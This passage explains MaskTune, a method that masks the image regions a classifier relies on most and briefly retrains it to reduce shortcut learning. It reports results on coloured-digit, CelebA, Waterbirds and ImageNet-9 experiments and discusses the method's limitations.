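2. Compute a map for every training image with a variant of Grad-CAM, using the class that the network predicts.
3. Black out the positions that score more than two standard deviations above the image's average.
4. Train the same network for one more epoch on the masked images, with a small learning rate.

The final step is short because longer training or a larger learning rate made the network forget what it had learned. The threshold came from trial and error. Lower thresholds removed too much of the picture, and a higher one removed almost nothing.

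In an experiment with handwritten digits, a small blue square appeared in 99% of the training images of digits 0 to 4 and 1% of those of digits 5 to 9. The test images reversed this pattern. MaskTune did much better than ordinary training and better than masking random areas, so the choice of area mattered. On CelebA, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 78.0%, compared with 47.2% for ordinary training, while average accuracy fell from 95.6% to 91.3%. On a corrected version of Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 80.8% to 86.4%.

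The method masks the top region whether or not it is a shortcut. If a network correctly recognises cows by their heads, masking the heads may teach it to use legs and hides, which would help when a head is out of view. But it may also teach the network to use the grass, which would be a new shortcut. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues accept that some of the new features may be spurious, but expect a network that uses a wider range of features to be more robust overall.

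Their results on ImageNet-9, a set of nine broad object classes, show a small net benefit:

| Test images | Ordinary training | After masking and further training |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Background from another picture of the same class | 89.8% | 91.1% |
| Background from a random picture | 75.6% | 78.6% |
| Object only | 85.6% | 88.1% |

The difference between the second and third rows measures how much a misleading background hurts. This difference fell only from 14.2 to 12.5 points, so the network still depended on backgrounds almost as much as before. The improvement on isolated objects suggests that the network also learned more about the objects themselves. These averages over nine classes could hide a class in which masking the object made the network rely more on the background.

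MaskTune shares a limitation with other regional deletions. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues note that it may fail when a camera or medical device slightly changes every pixel. Even when it works, it doesn't reveal what the network was using or whether the original cue still influences predictions. Training on the masked images teaches the network to classify without the cue, but doesn't penalise using the cue when it is present. Someone who suspects a hospital tag would still have to add the tag to new scans and see whether the predictions change.
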